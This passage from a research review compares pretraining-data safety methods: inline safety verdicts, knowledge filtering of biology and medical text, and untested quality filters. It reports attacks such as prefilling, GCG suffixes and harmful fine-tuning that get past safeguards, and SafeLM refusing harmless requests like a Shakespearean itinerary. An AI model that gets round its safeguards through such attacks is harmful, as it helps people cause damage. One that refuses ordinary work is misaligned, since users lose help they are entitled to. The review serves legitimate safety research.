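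Li, Tang and colleagues use labels more regularly. They split each page into passages of up to about 100 words and had a small safety classifier write a verdict after each one. After an unsafe passage, the verdict also names the type of harm, and a stop marker follows it. This trains the model to judge what it has just written and to stop if it is unsafe. In the artificial world, this cut the success rates of the two attacks to 7.6% and 2.2%.

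They also tested it on real web pages, using 1.7-billion-parameter models that each trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers, depending on when they had seen the verdicts. The last two columns give results for two sets of harmful requests attacked with GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a request.

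| Verdicts present in | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Later training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Labels in pretraining made the model safer before any later training. Harmful sentence openings succeeded as attacks 2.9% of the time, compared with 9.9% for a model pretrained without labels. But the labels did not protect against the attacks in the table unless later training used them too. Most of the improvement came from later training. Labels in pretraining roughly halved the remaining attack success rate, and reduced it by more than half on AdvBench.

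The verdicts also made the model better at recognising harm. It found 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for a model that had seen verdicts only in later training, though its share of false alarms was slightly higher. The gap narrowed as the models grew to 4 billion parameters, so labelling may matter less for the much larger models that companies now train.

The protection depends on who controls the model. In the main fine-tuning tests, the researchers assumed that a company hosts the model, mixes about 30 examples from the model's own instruction training into the customer's data, and prompts the model to begin with a verdict. With those measures, the model gave unsafe answers 0% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless data and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful data. Without them, as with a model that anyone can download, the rates were 20.8% and 79.5%.

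The same paper includes an independent test of SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*. SafeLM complied with almost no direct harmful requests, but after fine-tuning on harmful examples, both it and an ordinary model gave unsafe answers more than 75% of the time. It also refused some harmless requests, including one for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and one for a nappy advertisement. *Safety Pretraining* had reported no increase in needless refusals, but it used a different test. On a test of following instructions exactly, SafeLM scored 13.1%, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary model, though differences in the two models' instruction training may explain part of the gap.

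Attack success rates from different papers are not directly comparable. Two teams each tested an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model, before any safety training, on the same set of harmful sentence openings. One team found that 44% of the attacks succeeded, and the other found that 9.9% did. The models had trained on different mixtures and amounts of text, and the teams used different procedures to judge the results.

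### Filters that leave safety training intact

The strongest results in favour of filtering come from experiments that removed knowledge rather than offensive language. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. It used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 specialist documents, and flagged every page containing at least two of those terms. Its strong filter deleted all the flagged pages, 8.4% of the main corpus. For a short final stage of pretraining, a weaker version had a classifier recheck the flagged pages and kept those classified as harmless.

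The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. They then tried to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning on biological text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

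This shows that the filter's effect lasts, but not how a filtered model responds to safety training, because O'Brien and colleagues skipped instruction training. They did combine filtering with circuit breaking, a later safeguard that trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes harmful text. Filtering could not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, but circuit breaking offered some protection against this. An attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt overcame all the defences.

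Rathi and Radford tested how filtered models respond to later training. They filtered medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in three ways. The first deleted whole documents. The second left medical words in place but did not train the model to predict them. The third also replaced those words with a placeholder, so the model never saw them. They gave the resulting 1.8-billion-parameter models ordinary chat training, then taught them to refuse medical questions while answering other requests. They repeated the refusal training with three random seeds.

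| What the filter did | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced medical words | Twice as many as without filtering | No notable increase |
| Skipped medical words in training | Slightly fewer than without filtering | No notable increase |
| Deleted medical documents | Only slightly more than of ordinary requests | Many |

The third row is a reason for caution about filtering whole documents, because that model never properly learned which requests to refuse. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model with replaced words learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. If so, deleting documents may have left medical requests looking more familiar, because medical words survive in pages about other subjects. Quality filters also delete whole documents and don't remove any subject completely, so we shouldn't expect them to produce the benefit in the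 first row.

Fine-tuning on medical text could restore the lost ability, but this took the most text when words had been replaced. The model with replaced words needed 13 times as much text to recover as a model that had instead been through RMU, a method for making a trained model forget. The model with deleted documents needed 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

The two kinds of evidence conflict less than they appear to. A model that has never read about making a pathogen more infectious cannot explain how to do it, and a few hundred examples of rude answers will not teach it. Insults require no such knowledge, so a model could relearn them from a small amount of text. The durability O'Brien and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to how long a toxicity filter's effect would last.

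Rathi and Radford also write that Longpre and colleagues found that removing undesired text made it harder to get a model to refuse correctly. But Longpre and colleagues did not train their models to refuse anything, so they did not measure this. Their toxicity filters did make models worse at recognising toxic text, which makes trouble in safety training plausible.

### No trial of a quality filter

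In all of these trials on web text, the researchers started from a corpus that had already been through a quality filter. The table shows which one, and what they then removed.

| Trial | Quality filter behind the web text | Text removed because of its content | Outcome tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Pretraining* | FineWeb-Edu's | Pages with any harm score above 0 | Refusals after safety training and mathematics training |
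| Li, Tang and colleagues, web experiment | FineWeb-Edu's | None | Unsafe answers under attack |
| Rathi and Radford | FineWeb-Edu's | Medical words or documents | Refusals of medical questions |
| O'Brien and colleagues | DCLM's | Documents on dangerous biology | Recovery of the removed knowledge |

Every model within a trial had the same quality filter, so none of these trials can show how it affected safety training. When *Safety Pretraining* compares "everything" with "only pages scored 0", the "everything" corpus is already a selection of educational pages with some code, mathematics and synthetic text. The educational-value filter left some harmful pages in, since the rewritten pages were originally harmful pages in FineWeb-Edu.

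Some researchers treat a quality filter as a safety filter. Li, Tang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu as filtered for both quality and safety, although the prompt used to score its text does not mention harm. Their ordinary model gave unsafe answers to 64.2% of prefilled requests. If their description were right, that result would be a test of safety filtering.

Meta's remark was about how many safety examples a model needs, so a proper test would compare models pretrained with and without a quality filter after giving each one 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 examples. The trials above mostly gave every model the same set, which was large enough that nearly all of them refused direct requests afterwards. That hides any difference in how quickly they learned.

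This test may not require new pretraining. Penedo and colleagues released the models they trained on equal amounts of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, so a researcher could give both the same safety training at several doses. The result would cover only the educational-value filter and models of under 2 billion parameters.
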